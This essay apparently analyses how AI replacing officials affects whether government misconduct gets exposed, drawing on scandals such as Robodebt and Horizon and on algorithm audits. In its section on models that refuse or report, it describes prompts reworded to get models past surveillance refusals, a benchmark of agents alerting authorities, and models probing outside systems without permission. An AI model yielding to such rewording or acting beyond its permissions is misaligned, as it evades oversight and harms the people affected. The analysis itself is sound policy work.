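The most disputable premise is that the AI staff would be loyal to the leader and not to the law. Forethought doesn't think this would happen by default, and it expects heavy pressure, especially in armies and governments, for systems that respect the law. But it gives several reasons that pressure might fail. Leaders have legitimate authority, so a system that obeys them will usually look normal. Nobody has settled what a system should do if two authorities disagree about what is legal, or if it lacks the context to judge. And in a war or a pandemic there may be little time to argue about it.

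In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on whether those directives are lawful. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but the president goes ahead, and the courts, under pressure, allow it. The president then needs hardly anyone's cooperation, so decisions are about as concentrated as they can be. Cheap AI labour could also let a leader use powers that governments often lack the staff to use, for instance by enforcing minor regulations against political opponents while ignoring everyone else's violations.

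The president in this scenario does not act secretly, however, because replacing a civil service is highly visible. The officials who leave know how their departments worked and no longer have jobs to protect. In Pozen's terms, the instructions given to the machines would be a shallow secret, since the public would know that machines run the ministry but not what they have been told to do. The former officials could reveal little about those instructions, as they would know nothing about orders given after they left.

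Smaller schemes could avoid attracting attention. Ranking 4,000 applications doesn't require a system that outperforms the best human experts, and a minister could introduce a less capable one as a modest efficiency measure without dismissing anybody. Hidden decisions of this size could therefore lose their human witnesses before the AI that Forethought describes exists.

### Logs, engineers and suppliers

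Software can also create evidence that people don't. A company that supplies a language model can store every instruction word for word, with the time and the account it came from. If the minister typed that the model should favour marginal districts, the log would prove her purpose. Forethought wants AI developers to record and review how people use their systems, along with each user's role, because some misuse only becomes apparent over many sessions.

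The people with something to hide may control the log. A ministry could run the model on its own computers and delete the records each week. Forethought expects AI company chiefs to ask for unmonitored access on the grounds that it makes them more productive or reduces legal liability, and heads of state to cite national security. Even if a log survives, it exposes nothing until someone outside the group has permission and a reason to open it, just as the files in Hoover's cabinets exposed nothing before the burglary.

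Engineers are more promising, since somebody has to build, install and maintain these systems, and people who work at AI companies do speak up. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and publicly accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". It also cites a *New York Times* report from the end of September that OpenAI staff had warned of poor supervision of model tests, and that executives had set the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases.

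These employees were complaining about their own companies, whose work they understood. An engineer at the transport ministry's supplier would be in a weaker position. She might see that the ministry had uploaded 4,000 documents and received a ranking, but she would suspect something only if she knew the country's electoral map and thought to check the ranking against it. Many customers also pay suppliers not to look at their data. And if AI takes over the development of AI, as Forethought expects, the companies will have fewer engineers who could notice misuse.

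### Models that refuse or report

Perhaps AI systems could do what the clerks used to do. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and Forethought proposes training them to refuse to help with coups too. Its proposed rules would require AI systems to obey the law and bar government AI systems from serving partisan interests. A model that followed those rules would refuse to rank towns by their electoral value.

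*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, which gives AI agents (models that can use tools such as email) evidence of serious harm and measures how often they contact the authorities or the media. The paper reports that recent evaluations of leading models show that agents can blow the whistle or escalate in this way. It also cites Anthropic's documentation for its Fable 5 model, which records high refusal rates across the company's models on a mix of tasks that included surveillance. In the paper's own experiments, however, fairly simple changes to a prompt could get leading models to carry out surveillance.

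That finding weakens the analogy with clerks. A clerk who refuses an improper order remembers it, so the minister takes a risk each time she asks. If a model refuses, she can reword the request until it complies, and each refusal leaves at most a log entry. She could also disguise her aim, perhaps by asking for "regional balance" and supplying a list of regions that matches the marginal districts. Forethought concedes that models may not recognise misuse in a single session, because much of it looks like legal activity.

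Copies of a model also vary less than people do. Among 1,000 clerks, one may be unusually brave or have a grudge, and that person's leak or refusal may be enough. If 1,000 copies of a model get the same instruction, they will mostly respond alike, so in Grimes's formula they count as closer to one person than to 1,000.

Forethought recommends that governments develop military AI with systems from several independent companies, and the same idea could apply to ministries. Whether it helps depends on who has a veto. Suppose five companies' models would each refuse the road scheme 90% of the time, independently of the others. If all five have to take part, the chance that none refuses is 1 in 100,000. But if the minister needs only one and can try all five, having more suppliers would make her task easier, because the chance that at least one agrees is 41%, compared with 10% for a single supplier.

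Reporting raises harder problems than refusing. Suppose a government's AI systems handle 10 million files a year, of which 100 involve serious wrongdoing. If the systems report 90% of those and wrongly report one in 10,000 of the rest, they will produce 90 true reports and about 1,000 false ones. An inspector's office could sort through that many. But if the reports went straight to the police or the press, hundreds of innocent people might come under suspicion, each on the basis of a few documents that the system couldn't ask anyone to explain. Someone with a grudge could also plant documents for the system to find.

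Another objection is that developers are trying hard to prevent AI systems from contacting outsiders on their own judgement. Lau and colleagues note that several companies disclosed in September 2026 that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including American and Australian government websites in OpenAI's case. It may be difficult to train a model to go around its users only when they are doing wrong, particularly when it often misjudges whether they are. People would also hesitate to give confidential documents to a system that might forward them.

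A reasonable compromise would let models refuse, but let them report only to a designated body outside the user's control, such as an auditor or an ombudsman. This would avoid most of the harm from false alarms. However, the government would have to set up the reporting channel and keep it running, and the governments that most need one are the least likely to do so.

### Whistleblower law for AI staff

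For now, people still do most of the reporting of wrongdoing, and the law affects how much they risk by doing it. The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects most civil servants who expose illegality, waste, corruption or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Employees of private companies have a patchwork of protections, most of them for reporting particular kinds of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this leaves AI staff exposed, because many things that worry them aren't illegal yet.

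California's SB 53, a state law on the most advanced AI systems, protects some warnings about safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the risk must be "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model that secretly favours some towns over others would fall far below this threshold.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support, would set a lower bar by protecting people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would also cover reports of security lapses and violations of federal laws on the development and use of AI, and would protect current staff,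 former employees and contractors. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary, says workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, but does not list the press, where Snowden and Buxtun went. It also says that workers who suffered retaliation could win their jobs back with double back pay.

This bill might still not protect an engineer who discovered the road scheme. The scheme doesn't obviously endanger anyone's health or safety, so she would have to show she reasonably believed the ministry or her employer was breaking a federal law on AI, and there might not be one that applied.

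The bill has made slow progress. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to fast-track the original. It was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

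A separate House package, the draft Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would also override, for three years, state rules on how companies build AI models, and that one sponsor's office expected it to bring California's frontier safety law, SB 53, under federal control. It is unclear what would happen to SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

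In the European Union, people can confidentially report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the EU's AI Office. A report doesn't have to involve a catastrophe, but the channel is designed for breaches of that Act alone. The Act's strictest rules for public services concern decisions about individuals, such as who gets a benefit, so a scheme that divides road funding among towns might fall outside them.

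Even under a well-drafted law, an employer's motive is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one in such a position can prove retaliation. Her former coworkers have to decide whether to speak up without knowing which account is true.

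American law currently gives its broadest whistleblower protection to civil servants, the people a ministry would replace with AI. If a model takes over from 25 government assessors, knowledge of the scheme passes from them to the supplier's engineers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers the assessors but not the engineers.

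## People harmed by automated decisions, and why their complaints took years to count

If a model replaces the assessors in the road scheme, the towns that lose money can still complain, and fire-alarm oversight relies on such complaints. Four well-documented scandals show how long it can take to prove them right: Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the British Post Office's Horizon accounts and Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system. In each, officials relying at least partly on software demanded money from people who owed nothing, or far less than claimed. Victims protested years before anyone with authority established that they were right.

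### Robodebt

An Australian's benefit depends on what she earns each fortnight, but the tax data the Department of Human Services used showed her income for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how, from 2015, the department divided the year's income by 26 and compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, she had to show that she had not under-reported. If she couldn't, the department demanded money back.

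Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, and nothing from January to June. She claims benefits only from January to June and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her earnings over the full year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights when she was claiming. To keep the rules simple, say the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The department would conclude that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight and that it had overpaid her by A$450 each time. It would bill her for A$5,850 that she did not owe.

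Income averaging is reliable only for people whose pay stays the same all year. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it suits students particularly badly because the tax and academic years don't coincide. *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds* (Jenkins, 2021) reports that a federal judge found the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimates that the government pursued 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors.

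Recipients could read the letters and, with some effort, follow the arithmetic, but officials concealed the legal problem. The Department of Social Services had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful, yet the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers at Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

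By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting the complaints. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. The Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and Human Services restarted it.

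Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, had just reached the opposite conclusion. In March 2017 he ruled that averaging people's income was an unlawful way to raise debts, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous similar rulings at the tribunal's first tier. But the tribunal didn't publish first-tier rulings on benefits, and each ruling applied only to its own case. The department could accept losing one person's case and go on averaging everyone else's income. If it had appealed, a higher tier would have had to rule in public.

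The scheme ended in November 2019. The Solicitor-General had advised the government in September that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and the government then conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato, a recipient, had brought. In 2020 the government promised to repay more than A$720 million. The following year the court approved a class-action settlement of another A$112 million, including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest.

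A new government then set up a royal commission, whose hearings produced evidence that the claimants had lacked when they settled, and they went back to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, bringing the total to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The Federal Court of Australia considered the new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a judgment of 23 June whose official catchwords include "fiasco in public administration". Withnell and Wilson won't face prosecution on the commission's referral, because criminal courts can't hear the key admissions they made to it.

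### Dutch childcare benefits

The main fault in the Netherlands was a harsh legal rule. Parents who received a childcare allowance had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they made a mistake on a form or paid too little of their share, the tax office could take back the entire allowance. A mother who had received €12,000 and underpaid by €300 might have to repay all €12,000.

Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) says the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that fines raised one couple's debt from €30,000 to €170,000 and that the authorities took their two young daughters into care.

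From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, which helped it decide whom to check. For a time, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials also treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion and stopped payments without giving reasons, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). Parents knew that their payments had stopped, but they couldn't see their risk scores or compare them with anyone else's.

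In 2014 the Dutch tax office stopped the childcare allowances of several hundred families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up their cases, and the National Ombudsman sided with the families in 2017, but the tax office still resisted. Judges had supported its approach for years. The highest administrative court interpreted the law as requiring full repayment until October 2019, when it abandoned that interpretation.

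*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, concludes that the administrative courts knew how devastating the effects of the government's fraud policy were and ignored them. It also blames members of parliament and journalists for pushing the government to be tough on fraud. Parents therefore had to take their complaints to institutions that had asked for the policy or approved it. An earlier parliamentary inquiry had established in December 2020 that parents had been treated unjustly, and the government resigned a month later.

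Compensation has been difficult, partly because the state struggled to work out who had been a victim. It offered a standard payment of €30,000. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) describes a June 2026 report in the newspaper NRC, based on unnamed sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 recipients had not been victims. At €30,000 each, 20,000 payments would total €600 million.

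### Horizon

Horizon was ordinary accounting software that the Post Office began installing in 1999 in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. Fujitsu maintained it. Several bugs could make cash appear to be missing. One, found in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, froze the screen while the operator was confirming a cash delivery. Each extra press of enter recorded the delivery again, which left the branch with a false shortfall of £24,000.

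Subpostmasters' contracts made them liable for shortfalls, and many used their savings to cover them. Others went to prison. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (Press Association, October 2026). The official inquiry found that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, according to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*.

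Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, began questioning Horizon's figures in 2000. The Post Office ended his contract three years later. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* printed the stories of seven subpostmasters, but the Post Office kept insisting that the system was robust. It had spent heavily on Horizon and had used its data to win convictions, so admitting to serious bugs would have meant reopening those cases. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair now accepts that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

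Bates and 554 others got proof by suing the Post Office together. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors and showed that Fujitsu's engineers could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case.

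Appeal judges began quashing convictions in larger numbers in 2021, but many victims were still waiting when a television drama about Bates, broadcast in January 2024, angered the public. Parliament then passed a law that cleared people as a group. It has quashed 611 convictions, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion by 30 September 2026, and officials had settled 87% of claims. The scheme for people with convictions will take applications until July 2027.

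### MiDAS

Michigan made a version of the Robodebt mistake two years before Australia did. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. A man who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost his job would appear to be earning $500 a week while claiming benefits.

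The agency sent questionnaires to people the software had flagged, often through online accounts they no longer checked. If they didn't reply, the agency could find them guilty of fraud, with penalties of up to four times the disputed sum. It then took money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015 (Michigan Public, 2022).

Claimants went to legal clinics and union lawyers, who sued in 2015. Around September of that year, the agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone. In December 2016, its own review showed that about 93% of some 22,000 such findings had been wrong. Findings in which employees had played some part were more reliable, but the agency still reversed about 44% of them in a wider review the following year.

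The state repaid the money it had taken but fought claims for damages, arguing that the victims had missed Michigan's six-month deadline to sue. The state's supreme court unanimously rejected that argument in 2019, according to Gongwer, a local news service. But it limited the case to people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). MiDAS had been running for 17 months by that date. Anyone who lost money during those months and spent six months trying to resolve the problem with the agency had missed the deadline before the pattern was clear.

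A change of party made little difference at first. Michigan Public notes that Dana Nessel, a Democrat, called the agency's conduct "egregious" while campaigning to replace a Republican attorney general, but appealed against the victims once in office. The state lost in July 2022 and agreed that October to pay $20 million. A court gave the agreement preliminary approval in January 2023, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023).

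### How long it took

Thousands of people knew that these systems existed, so in the table, public proof begins with the first ruling, admission or official review establishing that the fault went beyond individual cases. The correction lag is the time from that proof to the latest stage of repair.

| System | Began | General fault proved | Detection lag | Practice ended | Latest stage of repair | Correction lag |
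|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | November 2019 | Second settlement in court, June 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2004 | December 2020 | About 16 years | 2019 | Payments in dispute, June 2026 | At least 5½ years |
| Horizon | 1999 | December 2019 | About 20 years | Prosecutions ended by 2015 | 87% of claims settled, September 2026 | At least 6 years 9 months |
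| MiDAS | October 2013 | December 2016 | 3 years 2 months | About September 2015 | Settlement provisionally approved, January 2023 | 6 years 1 month |

Robodebt was arguably detected much earlier. Whiteford warned about the averaging in 2017, though he remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", as he told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. If public proof dates from the criticism of January 2017, detection took 18 months, and the government continued the scheme for nearly three more years after the fault was public. The delay then seems to reflect a failure of the fourth and fifth conditions more than a failure to notice, because nobody had yet obtained the legal advice or a ruling that bound the department.

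Most Robodebt victims got their money back long before 2026, and Michigan repaid what it had taken, but a refund doesn't undo a bankruptcy or a prison sentence. The victims were still arguing about those losses six years later, so the correction lags are less harsh than they may look.

### Why the complaints didn't add up

Each victim saw only their own case. Suppose a bug like the one at Dalmellington creates a false shortfall in one branch out of 200 each year. Across 12,000 branches, that would be 60 false shortfalls a year, enough for the Post Office and Fujitsu to have spotted a pattern. A single subpostmaster would expect to see the bug once in 200 years, so when it happened she would probably blame herself or an assistant. Post Office helpline staff told some callers that nobody else was having trouble.

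Being accused also made victims less credible, because a person accused of stealing has an obvious reason to blame the computer and some subpostmasters really had stolen. The share of complaints that were justified would have been better evidence than any single protest. Officials could have calculated that share for Robodebt from the tribunal's rulings if anyone had been collecting them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency identify rulings with wider significance and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

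People had to disprove the systems' results, so judging the systems by how many people succeeded would make them look more accurate than they were. Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a recipient might need payslips from a job she had left years earlier. If she couldn't find them, the department recorded a debt whether or not she owed anything. Michigan did much the same to people who never saw its questionnaire.

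English courts made this worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. In Horizon cases the best evidence was in Fujitsu's error log, and defendants who didn't know the log existed couldn't ask for it. Some defendants pleaded guilty to lesser charges to avoid prison. The Post Office could then cite those convictions as a sign that Horizon was reliable.

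Victims have faced the same difficulty in the compensation schemes. The Department for Business and Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* sets out rules under which a claimant whose records have disappeared can still qualify, but only with evidence that a Horizon shortfall more likely than not took place. Some test of this kind is hard to avoid. The Dutch took a more generous approach and, if NRC's sources are right, paid hundreds of millions of euros to people they had not harmed.

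Agencies also had a strong incentive to settle. At the average Robodebt debt of A$4,100, cancelling 1,000 debts would cost about A$4 million, or 0.2% of the total claimed, while losing one case that set a precedent could cost all of it. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the judge with little to decide. The department tried this with Amato too, cutting her debt from A$2,754 to A$1.48, but she still wanted about A$92 in interest on the tax refund it had seized, and that claim kept the case going until the government conceded.

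A caseworker who cancels a doubtful debt helps the person she is dealing with, and most victims sensibly accept the cancellation. As a result, the strongest challenges disappear first, even without a conspiracy.

### What this implies for subtler systems

These systems were mostly simple rules or ordinary software. Robodebt relied on simple division that was easy to check, and Horizon had bugs that any large accounting program might have. Only the Dutch risk model learned from data, and it chose whom to investigate, while a legal rule did the worst damage. There were many victims, and each received a demand for money. Their complaints still took years to count, and complaints could well take longer against a system that makes small, complicated errors affecting only a few people.

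Robodebt gives a rough idea of how the number of people harmed affects the chance of a court challenge. Before the government abandoned income averaging, two individual test cases, Masterton's and Amato's, had reached the Federal Court, or about one for every 216,000 people affected. At the same rate, a system that harmed 5,000 people would have about a 2% chance of producing a test case. The true rate must vary with what is at stake, and many Robodebt victims may have held back because someone else was already suing. Horizon harmed far fewer people, but many of them lost their livelihoods, and 555 joined the lawsuit.

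All four systems came to light even though the victims were often poor, in debt and under suspicion of fraud. Investigators also later found that officials had misled both an ombudsman and the colleagues who prepared a proposal for ministers. More intelligent software wouldn't make people any less angry about losing money they were owed. These are good reasons to expect that if a government wrongly takes money from tens of thousands of people, someone will eventually prove it.

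Like the older secrets, these cases include only systems that someone has exposed. Until recently, they would have left out Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program that some branches used from 1992 to 2000. Lloyd reports that the consulting firm Kroll found Capture was probably faulty too, but only in 2024, 32 years after its introduction and after Horizon had become a national scandal. In October 2026 the government announced an investigation into other programs that branches had used before Horizon.

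### Benefits never offered

The four systems all sent their victims a bill, which gave them something to dispute. Many automated decisions leave a person's situation unchanged, and she receives no letter. For example, a department might use a model to choose which families to tell about a subsidy or which employers to inspect. Someone the model passes over usually doesn't know she was considered.

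Suppose 100,000 households qualify for a €400 heating subsidy, and a ministry uses a model to choose 60,000 to invite. Of those invited, 70% claim. Of the other 40,000, only 10% hear about the subsidy some other way and claim it. If invitations would have worked equally well for them, another 24,000 households would have claimed, and together they miss out on €9.6 million. Even with full access to the ministry's records, nobody could identify those households, because nobody can know which of the uninvited would have claimed if invited. If the minister had set the model to favour marginal districts, she would have shifted a large sum of money for political reasons, and no household could have proved that it lost out.

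Something similar happened in American health care, apparently without anyone intending it. Hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offered extra help with complex illnesses. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it used the predicted cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. At one large hospital, correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward for extra help from 18% to 47%. Patients who were passed over had no reason to complain about a programme they had never been offered. The researchers found the bias because they could compare the scores with patients' medical records.

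Favours also draw few complaints. If a model steers tax inspectors away from the governing party's donors, the donors won't object, and each of the other taxpayers loses too little to notice.

The minister in the road scheme could use the same method. The 3,500 unsuccessful towns at least know they applied. If she instead had the model choose 500 towns and invited only those to apply, she could truthfully report that every applicant received money.

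## What reporters and outside researchers can find out

Reporters and academics can study thousands of cases at once, as Obermeyer's team did with hospital patients. A town that the minister never invited to apply has no rejection to complain about, but a reporter who compares every town in the country can see which ones got money. Reporters and academics can examine a decision system from outside in four main ways: requesting public records, negotiating access to the model, obtaining leaked documents or code, and sending the system test queries.

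### Public records and the COMPAS scores

In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. They requested and received from the sheriff's office the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial, matched them by name and date of birth to public court and jail records, and looked for new arrests within two years.

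They compared error rates for 7,214 people, treating a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. These are the results for the two largest groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
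| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, objected in *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, Equivant, that the reporters had ignored the different rates at which the two groups reoffended. The company argued that a score should carry the same risk whatever the defendant's race, and by that measure the results were close, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. Northpointe also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica replied in *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the racial gap in false alarms grew when the reporters counted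 only high scores.

Both sides had their arithmetic right. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends, the software misses a share m of those people, and a share v of everyone it flags goes on to reoffend. In a group of N people, it correctly flags Np(1 − m). For every v people it flags correctly it flags 1 − v wrongly, so it wrongly flags Np(1 − m)(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate f:

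f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If 60% of the people the software flags in each group go on to reoffend, and it misses 35% of each group's reoffenders, then it wrongly flags 45% of the people who don't reoffend in a group where 51% do, and 28% in a group where 39% do. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores the year before. All three rates can't be equal across groups unless the groups reoffend equally often or the software never flags anyone wrongly. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most, because data can't settle that question.

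The reporters made one mistake that inflated the number of reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that the two-year reoffending rate across the whole dataset should have been 36.2%, not the 45.1% ProPublica reported. The correction had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates. Critics could check the work because ProPublica had published its data. Northpointe kept its formula secret, and Wisconsin's highest court still allowed judges to consider the scores in State v. Loomis.

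Records like these show what a system did to whom. Suppose that in the road scheme, 800 of the 4,000 towns are in marginal districts, and they win 200 of the 500 awards. A quarter of the marginal towns then get money, compared with 9% of the others, a gap far too large to be chance. If a reporter also obtains the applications, she can compare towns with similar traffic and potholes. If the gap remains, those differences can't explain it, and she has strong evidence that politics affected the ranking. The minister could still attribute the gap to some factor missing from the files.

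Records requests can also show that officials have kept using a discredited tool. The Netherlands phased out a scorecard for detecting welfare fraud in 2020. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how a European investigative newsroom spent four months requesting documents and found that several municipalities were still using separate software with an identical scoring formula.

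### Getting inside Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's models

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of breaking the rules, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* explains how Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analyzed the model. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' opinions and comments on appearance. The model ran this information through 500 decision trees, each of which applied up to nine tests and corrected errors made by the trees before it.

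The reporters needed nearly two years to obtain this material. Lighthouse Reports (2023) says that they made more than 100 records requests across a dozen countries, and that of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them the model itself. The city refused to hand over the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts instead. When the reporters inspected the code behind the charts, they found that the city had accidentally included that data, without names or postcodes. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

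Because the reporters had the model and the data, they could run experiments. They made two copies of the dataset, changed everyone in one to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. The women were 1.25 times as likely as the men to land in the high-risk group. Changing everyone's Dutch skills from strong to poor made them 2.22 times as likely to land there. When the reporters changed several traits together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

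These tests show that the model reacted to gender and language themselves, which a comparison of real men and women couldn't establish. To find out whether the model was more often wrong about women, the reporters also needed to know who in the data had committed fraud, and Rotterdam withheld that information. They still found good reasons to distrust the model. Age was its most important input, yet only 52 people in the training data were under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880.

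Rotterdam had stopped using the model before anyone outside government could do this work. According to the WIRED and Lighthouse story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, the city paused it in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that residents couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results. The reporters didn't publish until 2023, but they explained the system to the public far better than the auditors had.

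Amsterdam was much more cooperative. In January 2023, Lighthouse asked for the code and documents behind Smart Check, a model the city was developing to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says the city complied immediately. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so over eight months the reporters designed tests and officials ran them, sending back the totals.

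In a trial without consequences for applicants, the first version was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than those with it. The city changed how much weight past cases had in training, and most of the gap between nationalities vanished. It then used the revised model on real applications from June to August 2023. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also produced more investigations without getting noticeably better at finding applications that deserved one, and the city shelved it that November.

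Lighthouse overstates a theorem when it adds that reducing one kind of unfairness was mathematically bound to worsen another. Under the theorem, the fairness measures can't all be equal across groups when the groups differ, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once.

The reporters acknowledge that Amsterdam could have sent them false numbers. They saw no sign of this, and the totals largely matched the city's unpublished reports, but the officials couldn't reproduce some of their own earlier results. A ministry with something to hide could run the requested tests on a cleaned-up copy of its model. To rule that out, an outsider would need to confirm that the tested model was the one in use, which requires access to the ministry's computers or an auditor with that access.

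Outsiders also see a skewed sample, because the agencies that give them access are probably better than average. Lighthouse concluded that Amsterdam had been so open because it had worked hard to make the model fair. A refusal is weak evidence of misconduct, because most honest agencies refuse too. If 5% of agencies are hiding misconduct and always refuse, and 90% of the others also refuse, a refusal raises the chance that an agency is hiding misconduct only from 5% to 5.5%.

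### A leak from Veterans Affairs

A leak can come from an agency that would never have agreed to disclosure. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, then led by Elon Musk. On his second day he wrote a program that used OpenAI models to find contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for American military veterans. The program labelled these contracts "MUNCHABLE".

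GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) recounts that a source gave ProPublica's reporters internal documents, including a memo about automating the choice of contracts. The source later gave them the code and some of its output. The reporters read the instructions, looked for mistakes in the output, and used public contracting records to check which contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs had ended. Then they talked to people who knew what those contracts were for.

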